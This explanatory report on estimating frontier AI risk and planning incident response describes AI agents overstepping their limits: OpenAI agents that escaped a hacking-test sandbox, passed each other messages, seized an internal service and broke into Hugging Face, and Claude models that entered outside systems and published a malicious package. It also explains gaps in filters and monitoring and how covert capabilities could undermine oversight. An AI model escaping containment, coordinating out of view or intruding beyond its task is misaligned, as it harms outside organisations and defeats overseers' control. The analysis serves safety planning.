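However, thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and multiplying such estimates makes the ambiguity worse. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 12%, the average interpretation in the studies described earlier, and assumes that safeguards would leave 40% of the harm. Another reader takes it to mean 0.1% and assumes that safeguards would leave 10%. Their products are 4.8% and 0.01%, a 480-fold difference, before either reader has estimated the size of the harm.

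Anthropic put one number on the harm in its first Risk Report, in February, when it said it was giving priority to sabotage that could increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. The increase is relative, so 50% would add half a percentage point to a likelihood of 1% and five points to a likelihood of 10%.

Anthropic rated this kind of risk "very low but not negligible" overall in February. In April, when it assessed a new model called Claude Mythos Preview, it rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it raised the rating to "low". The rated risk rose twice, but readers cannot tell from these ratings which rise was larger.

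The definition also changed. In February it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April and August versions exclude honest mistakes. According to ai.rud.is, an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs at Anthropic before the August report, apparently by accident. An event like that could have counted towards the February rating but not the August one. The rating rose even though the definition covered fewer kinds of failure.

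Anthropic says its arguments probably still support "very low", and that it chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had increased its uncertainty. The formula above gives a reason for the change, although ai.rud.is treats it as a precaution that the formal reasoning does not require. Anthropic's arguments give the chance of harm if they are sound, and surprising incidents make it less likely that they are. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a flaw from 1% to 3% nearly triples the total chance of harm, from 1.1 to 3.1 in 100,000, even though the argument has not changed.

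It would still be useful to know how much of the increase came from a new estimate and how much from caution. Paté-Cornell argues that a decision maker's preferences should not bias risk estimates and belong in the later decision about what to do. If a company raises a rating to be safe, it mixes caution into the estimate, and readers cannot separate them.

Anthropic adds two further risks to the total: misalignment that someone introduces on purpose, and harm through pathways outside its list of eight. It rates the first "low". As thezvi notes, this alone rules out an overall rating of "very low", because the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

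The argument also depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic reasons that it would probably have noticed if its models were badly misaligned, but it accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models could hide their behaviour well. The claims are therefore not independent, and the chance that the whole case is flawed is at least roughly as high as the chance that this claim is wrong.

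The report also covers the risk from automated AI research. Anthropic says "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of the worst effects, but it rates the current risk as low because its models cannot yet replace its researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that rating but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

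The August ratings apply to models that existed by 15 July 2026, and the next report is due by February 2027.

### Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Some researchers want developers to state in numbers how much risk they will accept. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes such risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given amount of harm, from capability thresholds. Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation guidance, for example, allows a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

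Koessler and colleagues do not think AI risk estimates are reliable enough for developers to base release decisions on them directly. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think risk thresholds should be used more directly if estimates become more reliable, and that regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

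Suppose a company will accept at most one extra successful attack every thousand years, and expects ten attempts a year. Its model may then raise an attacker's chance of success by no more than 0.01 percentage points, because 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001. The company would have to choose a capability threshold that keeps the increase within that limit. If it expects a hundred attempts a year, the permitted increase is ten times smaller. To do this calculation, the company has to state how many attempts it expects, an assumption that a capability threshold alone can leave hidden.

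No practical experiment could confirm an increase that small, so the company would still depend on expert judgement and would need a rule for combining the experts' estimates. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and three experts estimate the chance at 1 in 10 million, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000. The median estimate is a tenth of the limit, but the average is about 33 times the limit because the highest estimate dominates it. If the company could choose between the median and the average after seeing the estimates, it could choose whether the risk counted as within the limit.

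### Building an estimate from parts

Researchers build quantitative risk models to replace one large guess with several smaller ones. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues, working with SaferAI, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each splits an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated these quantities given particular AI scores on hacking benchmarks. The researchers then ran many simulations, each drawing a different set of plausible values, to obtain a range of outcomes.

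They found that AI increased the effectiveness, speed and reach of attacks, though in different ways for different attacks. Knowing how AI helps with each attack is more useful to a defender than a single overall probability. For instance, if AI mainly increases the number of attackers, a company might verify its customers more strictly, whereas if it mainly helps with one difficult step, the company can try to block help with that step.

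An estimate remains uncertain when it is split into parts. Suppose a model multiplies four quantities, and each could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the comparable range for the result is about ninefold in either direction (3^√4 = 9). If the same mistake affects all four, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81. Experts who have studied the same papers and benchmarks may well make the same mistakes.

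The approach suits cybercrime better than most of the risks in frontier safety frameworks, because attacks are common and some losses are on record. To estimate the risk of an AI model secretly sabotaging research, analysts would have to guess most of the inputs. They can still use a risk model to find out which guess affects the result most, and study that one first.

### Should developers publish numbers?

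One argument for describing the probability in words is that a number can look more certain than it is. A reader who sees "0.3%" may assume that somebody measured it, and may repeat it without its error range. Two staff members who agree on "low" might also argue for weeks over whether it means 0.1% or 1%, and learn little. In February, Anthropic used words more informatively by tying them to conditions. It considered harm from sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people reviewed their work closely. It considered such harm highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Outsiders can check which description is closer to the truth.

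The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, demands that developers publish their probabilities of catastrophe. The public could then see how much risk a company believes it is imposing, and whether its private estimate was far higher than its public language suggested. People could also notice more easily when the estimate changed.

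Developers have reasons to resist publishing an estimate. A high number could alarm investors and be cited in lawsuits, so a company that had to publish one would be tempted to choose a low figure, which might never be proved wrong. It would help to require companies to publish a range, their reasons for it and the range from their previous report, because they would then have to explain any sudden change. Anonymous estimates from individual staff would also be harder for the company to influence than a single company figure.

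Some staff already give numbers in public. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and The Straits Times gives the period as the next decade. His estimate is consistent with Anthropic's rating of "low" because the rating covers one company's existing models, while his estimate covers ten years of AI from every developer. Anyone comparing published probabilities has to check which event, period and AI systems each one covers.

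### How far apart the forecasters are

People's estimates differ widely even when they answer the same question. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, debated threats to humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) was a follow-up in which 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, spent weeks trying to understand why they disagreed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers.

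| Group | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |

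The concerned group's median estimate was about 170 times the sceptics', and weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Part of the disagreement was about timing. For a somewhat broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

Rosenberg and colleagues picked participants for their opposing views, which makes the gap between the two groups larger than it would be in a random sample. People who expect AI to be dangerous may also be more likely to become experts on its dangers. Superforecasters have earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years.

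The wording of a question also affects the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. That event is narrower, so it cannot be more likely than the broader one. The respondents probably did not have settled probabilities in mind and were influenced by the description they read.

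Earlier predictions help only a little in deciding whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. This counts somewhat in the experts' favour, but predicting how soon AI will win a mathematics medal is a different skill from predicting whether people will lose control of it. Participants whose short-term forecasts were more accurate also did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

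### When a rough estimate is enough

A decision maker often needs to know only whether a probability is above or below some level. Suppose a government values the loss from an existential catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, which is a deliberately low figure. It is considering a measure that would halve the risk for one year. The measure is worth its cost if:

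cost < 0.5 × yearly chance × $100 trillion

If the measure costs $500 million, it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 100,000. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptical group's 0.12% is about 1 in 64,000 a year, and the concerned group's 20% is about 1 in 350. Both figures are above the threshold, so both groups should support the measure.

If the measure costs $100 billion, it is worth taking only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is above 1 in 500. The concerned group should still support it, but the sceptics should not. More research on the probability could change this decision, but not the first. The result also depends on the value placed on the loss and on whether the measure would halve the risk, which may be no easier to estimate than the probability itself.

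## What would an impact analysis of a frontier AI developer contain?

An impact analysis of a frontier AI developer would list the functions that keep the public safe, what each depends on, and how long each could fail before harm to people outside the company became unacceptable. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contain no such list. To produce one, planners would have to count harm differently and treat more than stoppages as failures.

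### Counting harm outside the company

A conventional impact analysis would rank a frontier developer's chat service and billing system near the top, because the company loses money every hour they are down. It would rank the filters that block dangerous requests near the bottom, because the company would keep earning without them and most customers would notice nothing except perhaps fewer mistaken refusals. Losing the filters would hurt the company only later, if an attack followed and investigators traced it to the model.

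Planners have to identify the functions that protect the public and measure the harm to the public if those functions fail. The UK's impact tolerances are a partial precedent, since banks must consider intolerable harm to their customers. An AI developer also has to consider harm to people who aren't its customers, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used its products.

Counting public harm also changes the best response to a failure. The payment company needed to restart its service, but a developer whose filters stop working can limit the harm by stopping the model. Engineers call this failing closed, as opposed to failing open, in which the model keeps answering without its filters.

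Failing closed also does some harm, for example to a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes. The developer therefore needs one limit on how long the model may run unfiltered and another on how long customers can manage without the model. If these limits are one hour and eight hours, staff have an hour to repair the filters while the model runs. If they can't, they must switch the model off and restore it within eight hours.

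### Why availability is too narrow a measure

Continuity planners have traditionally concentrated on availability, meaning whether a system is running, but an AI system can be fully available and still do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their abilities. Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (2026) points out that nothing had malfunctioned. The models pursued their assigned goal in a way nobody had authorised, and an availability check would have found no fault.

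*When AI Fails, Everything Fails Differently* (Wasim, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose fraud-detection system fails. The bank switches to a backup within hours, as planned, but the backup has a false positive rate of 70% and declines the payments of thousands of honest customers. The bank has met its recovery time objective without restoring a usable service.

Wasim, who runs a risk consultancy, would add two targets to the usual recovery targets. A recovery accuracy objective sets the lowest acceptable performance after a system is restored. A recovery fairness objective requires that the fallback not reintroduce bias the AI was meant to remove. Wasim also recommends exercises in which staff deliberately degrade a model to see whether colleagues notice before customers do.

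An article on Risk and Resilience Hub, by a consultant who has his own method, suggests recording the "last known trusted state" of each AI system. The record covers the model version, its instructions, how fresh its data must be and the tests it has to pass, so that staff know what to restore. The article also calls for a named person with the authority to suspend the AI, and for a way to notice if its outputs had been wrong for a day. Without such a check, staff who switch to manual work may build on days of bad results.

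Wasim exaggerates how new the problem is by describing conventional failures as all-or-nothing. Quinn and colleagues already cover partial failures and altered data, and Risk and Resilience Hub accepts that planners have always struggled with systems that are available but produce wrong results. It argues that AI makes such failures common, partly because the same request can produce different answers at different times. Neither Wasim nor Risk and Resilience Hub offers evidence that the new targets improve recovery. Both address companies that use AI, such as banks, and focus mainly on harm to those companies and their customers.

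A developer can still adapt the ideas. An accuracy objective for a filter might require it to catch at least 95% of a standard set of dangerous requests before staff put it back into service. The objective should also limit mistaken blocks, since a filter that blocks everything would catch every dangerous request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a filter on new data, then verified that it would still generally catch harmful content while letting through more harmless requests.

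Detection is a harder problem than recovery. When a website goes down, customers complain within minutes, but when a filter stops, they have no reason to. The fault may last until the next check, so a developer has to plan for:

time between checks + time to restore ≤ longest tolerable gap

A safeguard's longest tolerable gap is equivalent to the maximum tolerable period of disruption. If that limit is one hour and staff need 10 minutes to restore the filter, they must check that it is working at least every 50 minutes. If they checked once a month, the filter could be off for 30 days, and halving the repair time would shorten that by only five minutes.

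### Four functions at an invented developer

Suppose a developer runs a public chat service, sells access to its models through cloud companies, and uses AI agents for much of its own research. Its most capable model could help people make biological weapons. The table shows part of its impact analysis, with invented numbers. Model weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

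| Function | Depends on | Harm if it stops | Longest tolerable gap | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking of dangerous requests | Filters; the written rules and data used to train them; settings that send traffic through them | Someone gets help with a biological weapon | 1 hour | Refuse all biology questions, or switch the model off |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Logs of what agents do; a model that reads the logs; staff who follow up alerts | An agent sabotages research or damages systems unseen | 8 hours if logging continues; 30 minutes if it stops | Pause agents that can reach sensitive systems |
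| Protection of model weights | Approval by two people; the staff sign-in system; a cap on outgoing data | A thief runs the model without any safeguards | 15 minutes | Disconnect the computers that hold the weights |
| Ability to withdraw a model | A list of everywhere it runs; cloud companies' cooperation; the staff sign-in system; someone with authority to decide | A model that staff know to be dangerous keeps running | 24 hours when there is no emergency | Cancel customers' access keys |

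The planners follow ISO's advice to assume the worst moment, so they suppose that someone is already trying to build a weapon when the filters stop. The limit then depends on how quickly that person could get useful help. Anthropic reasons that this would take sustained conversations over weeks, according to ai.rud.is. thezvi thinks it plausible that a would-be attacker is stuck on one problem that a single exchange could solve. A 24-hour gap would be fairly safe if Anthropic is right, but even a few minutes could matter if thezvi is. The developer's one-hour limit is a compromise, and its planners can now ask biologists whether a single exchange could be enough.

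To stay within that hour, software could send ten dangerous test requests through each route to the model every half hour. If a working filter catches 95% of such requests and its misses are independent, it has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of missing all ten. Ten misses would therefore mean the filter was almost certainly off, although a single miss would be only weak evidence of that.

The limit for the internal agents depends on whether logging continues. If it does, staff can find out later what the agents did, but without logs they may never know. The agent that deleted computing jobs at Anthropic belonged to a group running unmonitored, which staff discovered only because of the deletion. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic cannot confirm that the deletion was a mistake, because it has no monitoring record to check. In late August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment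 and security efforts* that monitoring now covered most other internal use of agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

The time limit for the weights depends on how long they take to copy. If they occupy 2,000 gigabytes and the fastest outgoing connection carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, a thief needs about 27 minutes. The planners set the limit at 15 minutes to leave time to disconnect the computers. Capping outgoing data at 1% of that speed would lengthen the theft to about 44 hours, so keeping the cap in place gains far more time than a faster response team would.

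A time limit assumes that the safeguard works while it is running. ai.rud.is lists a cap on outgoing data and two-person approval among Anthropic's controls, but notes that the company does not design its protection to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The weights may be exposed to these attackers even when every control is working.

If a developer loses the ability to withdraw a model, nobody notices until there is an emergency. A 24-hour limit on this loss therefore means that staff must confirm every day that they could switch the model off, which they can do by rehearsing on a test copy.

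Comparing the rows of the dependency column shows that staff need the same sign-in system to approve access to the weights and to withdraw a model. An intruder who controlled this system could steal the weights and lock out the people trying to respond. The developer could fix this by giving two senior staff a way to switch models off that doesn't depend on the sign-in system.

### The filters that did not run

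A failure at Anthropic can be used to test the method. In May 2025, the company first released models with classifiers, or filters, that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

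The cause was the setting that turned off both the filters and their log. Anthropic meant this setting, a flag attached to the traffic, only for internal use. Without the log, reviewers received no alerts. The raw transcripts survived, but nobody had a reason to search them.

Anthropic's earlier plans show how many protections this removed. In a non-binding outline from October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of defence: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of the model's answers, and procedures for finding and fixing ways around the safeguards. If a partner needed looser safeguards, Anthropic would compensate by vetting that partner carefully.

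Outside vendors vetted the contractors on the feedback platforms, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, testing models by trying to make them misbehave. The vetting therefore didn't make up for the other gaps in security, probably because nobody knew about those gaps.

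Anthropic later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the human users had written in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same systems, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen contractor tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

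The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the 378. Anthropic itself says an attacker could have hidden in a testing job, yet staff read only about 8% of those 378 transcripts. If five of them had been real attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. The review also depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous biology, because staff did not read transcripts it did not flag, except any they had seen for other reasons.

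Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published when the filters had been off for about nine months, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low". In August, Anthropic raised that rating to "low", separately from its change to the misalignment rating. It had found no misuse, but it had found a mistake in its argument: the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist.

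### Would an impact analysis have found the gap sooner?

Planners who started from the blocking function would have had to list every route people use to reach a model, such as the public app, business customers' connections, staff tools and contractors' platforms. For each route, they would have recorded whether traffic passed through the filters and what could turn the filters off, such as the internal-use flag.

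Keeping the gap within a tolerable limit would then have required regular checks. Assuming steady traffic, a daily test on the feedback platforms would have found the fault after at most about 400,000 exchanges, and a monthly test after about 12 million. In the Business Continuity Institute's *Throwing the BIA Baby Out with Bathwater*, a tutor recalls early impact analyses as wish lists with "arbitrary guesses" at recovery times. A developer's limits would be guesses too, but the exact limit would hardly have mattered here, because nobody is likely to defend one of eleven months.

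Such a fault is easier to miss in a register organised by threats. An entry about attackers tricking the filters would lead staff to improve the filters, which the register would already list as a safeguard, but better filters would not catch traffic that never reaches them. thezvi says that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's filters, there would be a good chance that the person had gone around them.

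However, an impact analysis could have had the same omission. The staff who wrote the February report had to consider where biological risk could arise, and they left out the feedback platforms. They might have left the platforms out of a dependency map too. Anthropic's 2024 plan called for an automated inventory of all the software used in development and deployment, but that would not necessarily have helped. Such an inventory can list both a platform and a filter without showing that traffic from the platform bypasses the filter.

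A more reliable method would be to compare the number of exchanges counted by the computers that run the models with the number the filters examine. This would not depend on anyone remembering the platform. If the models handled 50 million exchanges a day and the filters examined 49 million, staff would have to explain the other million. Even this could have failed at Anthropic, because the contractors' traffic carried the internal-use flag and would have looked exempt. Somebody would still have had to ask why there was so much exempt traffic and who was producing it.

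The feedback platforms are one of several such cases. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's mistakes often last a long time and happen on a large scale. Anthropic had tried to keep a set of transcripts about deceptive AI behaviour out of its training data, but misconfigured filters let them through for several generations of models. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review. Anthropic already knew that it depended on the data filters, so scheduled checks could have caught the fault.

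An impact analysis would therefore probably have shortened the gap, if the planners had built their list of routes from traffic counts and questioned the exemptions. This judgement benefits from hindsight, since it is easy to design a check for a known fault. Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would look for the same problem, and their results would be a fairer test of this judgement.

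### Causes and unimagined harms

An impact analysis does not rank causes, such as a wrong setting, a faulty update, a malicious employee or an outside attack. Suppose the invented developer can afford either stricter screening of contractors, which helps if an attacker applies for a job, or an independent count of traffic, which helps if traffic bypasses the filters for any reason. To choose, the developer has to estimate how often each problem would arise and how much harm each measure would prevent.

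The analysis also sets no limit on harms nobody has imagined, because planners choose the functions by thinking about harms they already know. A new kind of harm therefore has no row in the table and no tolerable gap.

Anthropic's list of eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe has a similar weakness. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds that the company's case for low risk outside the list is that it tried its best to think of other possibilities. thezvi argues that if the company prepared specifically for the eight listed threats, dealing with them is little evidence that it could deal with unexpected ones.

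The ability to withdraw a model is more general than the other three functions, because it can stop a model from doing further harm, even of a kind nobody predicted. But staff can use it only after they notice the harm and decide that it justifies withdrawing the model.

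## How fast can an AI incident be contained, and what cannot be undone?

Developers took days, weeks or months to recognise the main AI incidents of 2026, then began containing them within hours. Faster detection would therefore have prevented more harm than faster repairs. Some harms, such as the theft of a model's weights, cannot be undone, so developers have to prevent them.

### How organisations test their plans

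The length of an incident has three parts:

duration = time to detect + time to decide + time to contain

Detection ends when someone at the organisation knows that something is wrong. The decision stage ends when a person with authority orders a response, and containment ends when the harm stops growing. A written plan can only give estimates of how long each stage will take, so continuity planners run exercises to measure the times.

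In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident while an organiser feeds them news. At the invented AI developer described earlier, the organiser might announce that the filters have been off for six hours and that the only executive who can withdraw the model is on a flight. This takes little effort and quickly exposes confusion about who decides, but it doesn't test whether the off switch works. In a live exercise, staff use the switch, for example to withdraw a test copy of the model from every cloud company. This takes longer to arrange and may cause a real outage. Neither kind of exercise measures how quickly staff detect an incident if they know the exercise is coming. To measure that, the organiser has to plant a harmless fault unannounced and wait for someone to notice.

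UK financial regulators require severe but plausible scenarios, which should strain the plan but be believable enough that managers can't dismiss them. The payment company might rehearse losing its data centre and its fraud-screening supplier on the same December Saturday. The weakness of this approach is that people tend to find plausible what they have already seen. In January 2026, a planner at an AI company could easily have rejected a scenario in which a model attacks another firm during a routine test.

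A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to its causes. UK regulators introduced the idea for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, asking them what would make their business unviable. An AI developer might start by imagining that a company phones to say one of the developer's models has just broken into its systems during a test. For that to happen, the model must have had internet access, either because somebody left a connection open or because the model found one. Nobody can have checked the connection beforehand or watched the test closely. As in an impact analysis, staff can investigate these conditions without first estimating how likely the phone call is.

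### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, began when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet; an internal team notices some of this activity |
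| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
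| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Counting from 8 July, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to detect the break-out and another five and a half hours to start containing it, so detection accounts for 98% of the delay. But this count understates how much of the delay came from people's decisions, because OpenAI's monitoring had already raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders who followed it up learned that agents were leaving each other messages and using the internal service to reach other parts of the network. The company had the information it needed but let the test continue, and it stopped such tests for good only 22 days later.

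Information also failed to reach the right people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responding on 5 July did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, which a team had seen in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company agrees that some could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the breach, since the agents exploited a different flaw in July, but it would have given investigators time before the tests resumed to discover that the agents were cooperating.

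Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research wrote a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May and June warnings and the response on 19 July.

Containment also took longer than the table suggests. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the activity, but it then found another model from the family and shut it down on 29 July. To withdraw a model, a developer has to know everywhere it runs. OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find this out, even though the models had never left the company.

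Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, sooner than OpenAI did, by using AI to separate real signals from routine noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' logs, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A live exercise with realistic logs could have exposed this unexpected dependence on commercial models in advance. The attack happened on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

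### Anthropic's test incidents and the exposed key

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model got into an outside organisation's real systems in six of these runs, across three incidents. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

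Anthropic responded quickly once it began the review on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, identified the three incidents on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. But the earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained about this delay in a letter to the company.

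The review missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, among additional test runs that had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and found nothing else as serious.

Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A review of a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06).

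The same outside company, Irregular, built all four tests that went wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that this makes the incidents a problem with the supply of tests, not four separate model failures. The shared supplier explains how Claude got onto the internet but not what it did there. Anthropic itself concluded that its models had been reckless and had dismissed evidence that their targets were real. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

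In April 2026, a tip from outside Anthropic revealed that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models for purposes other than their assigned work. The Next Web reports that this route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

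| Incident | Time before the company recognised it | Response after that | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July break-out | 11½ days | Began stopping tests in 5½ hours | Its own monitoring |
| First three Claude incidents | Up to about 3 months | Stopped tests the same day | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth Claude incident | About 7 months | Too late to interrupt the run | Preparation for METR's investigation |
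| Exposed access key | Several weeks | Contained within 90 minutes | An outside tip |

If "several weeks" means three, the 90 minutes were about 0.3% of the time the key was usable. Anthropic would have scored excellently in an exercise that began with the tip, but that exercise would not have tested anything about the other 99.7%.

These are only the incidents that companies found and disclosed. Any that nobody has noticed would make detection look worse still.

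### What the delays imply for a recovery target

A developer could set its target by working back from the harm. In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access about 32.4 hours before their first break-in outside the company, into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. On 19 July, responders took about 5.6 hours from the alert to begin stopping the tests. If they had needed the same time on 8 July, the latest useful moment for detection would have been:

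32.4 − 5.6 = 26.8 hours after the agents got out

A thorough daily check could barely have met that limit. If the only goal had been to protect Hugging Face, the limit would have been about 71 hours, since the agents first extracted confidential information from its systems 76.5 hours after regaining access.

Claude caused harm much faster in one of Anthropic's incidents, when it published a malicious software package in a public repository. The repository's automatic security removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. A 5.6-hour response would have come too late even if staff had noticed the package the moment it appeared. That response time was also too slow at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents read 956 stored passwords and keys less than three hours after the alert.

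Hacking tests therefore need a containment target of minutes or less, which leaves no time for a meeting. The developer has to decide in advance what should stop a test and let software stop it. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm does little harm here, because staff can run the test again. Withdrawing a public model by mistake could disrupt hospitals and businesses, so a developer has better reason to involve a person in that decision and accept a slower target.

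### Response plans and reporting deadlines

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published before these incidents, draws on how cybersecurity teams handle attacks to propose ways to restrict or withdraw AI models. These range from blocking particular users or limiting a model's features to shutting it down. The paper recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams to plan their responses, and agree with business customers in advance that the developer may use these measures. Customers who have accepted that a model could be withdrawn suddenly are more likely to have a fallback.

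OpenAI outlines its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its Frontier Governance Framework. A report can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the relevant teams. Those teams investigate the cause, contain the harm, fix underlying problems and check whether the law requires a report. The published outline gives no target time for any of these steps.

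The planned changes to this response plan suggest where it fell short in July. OpenAI found that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident. It is now defining which warning signs staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. These changes are meant to shorten the time it takes to decide. A rule that unauthorised messages between agents always stop a test would have required staff to stop the test on 27 June, without relying on the judgement of whoever was on call.

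Less is known about Anthropic's procedures. Casar complains in his letter that the company did not fully answer a question about when staff must escalate an incident to leadership or report it to the government.

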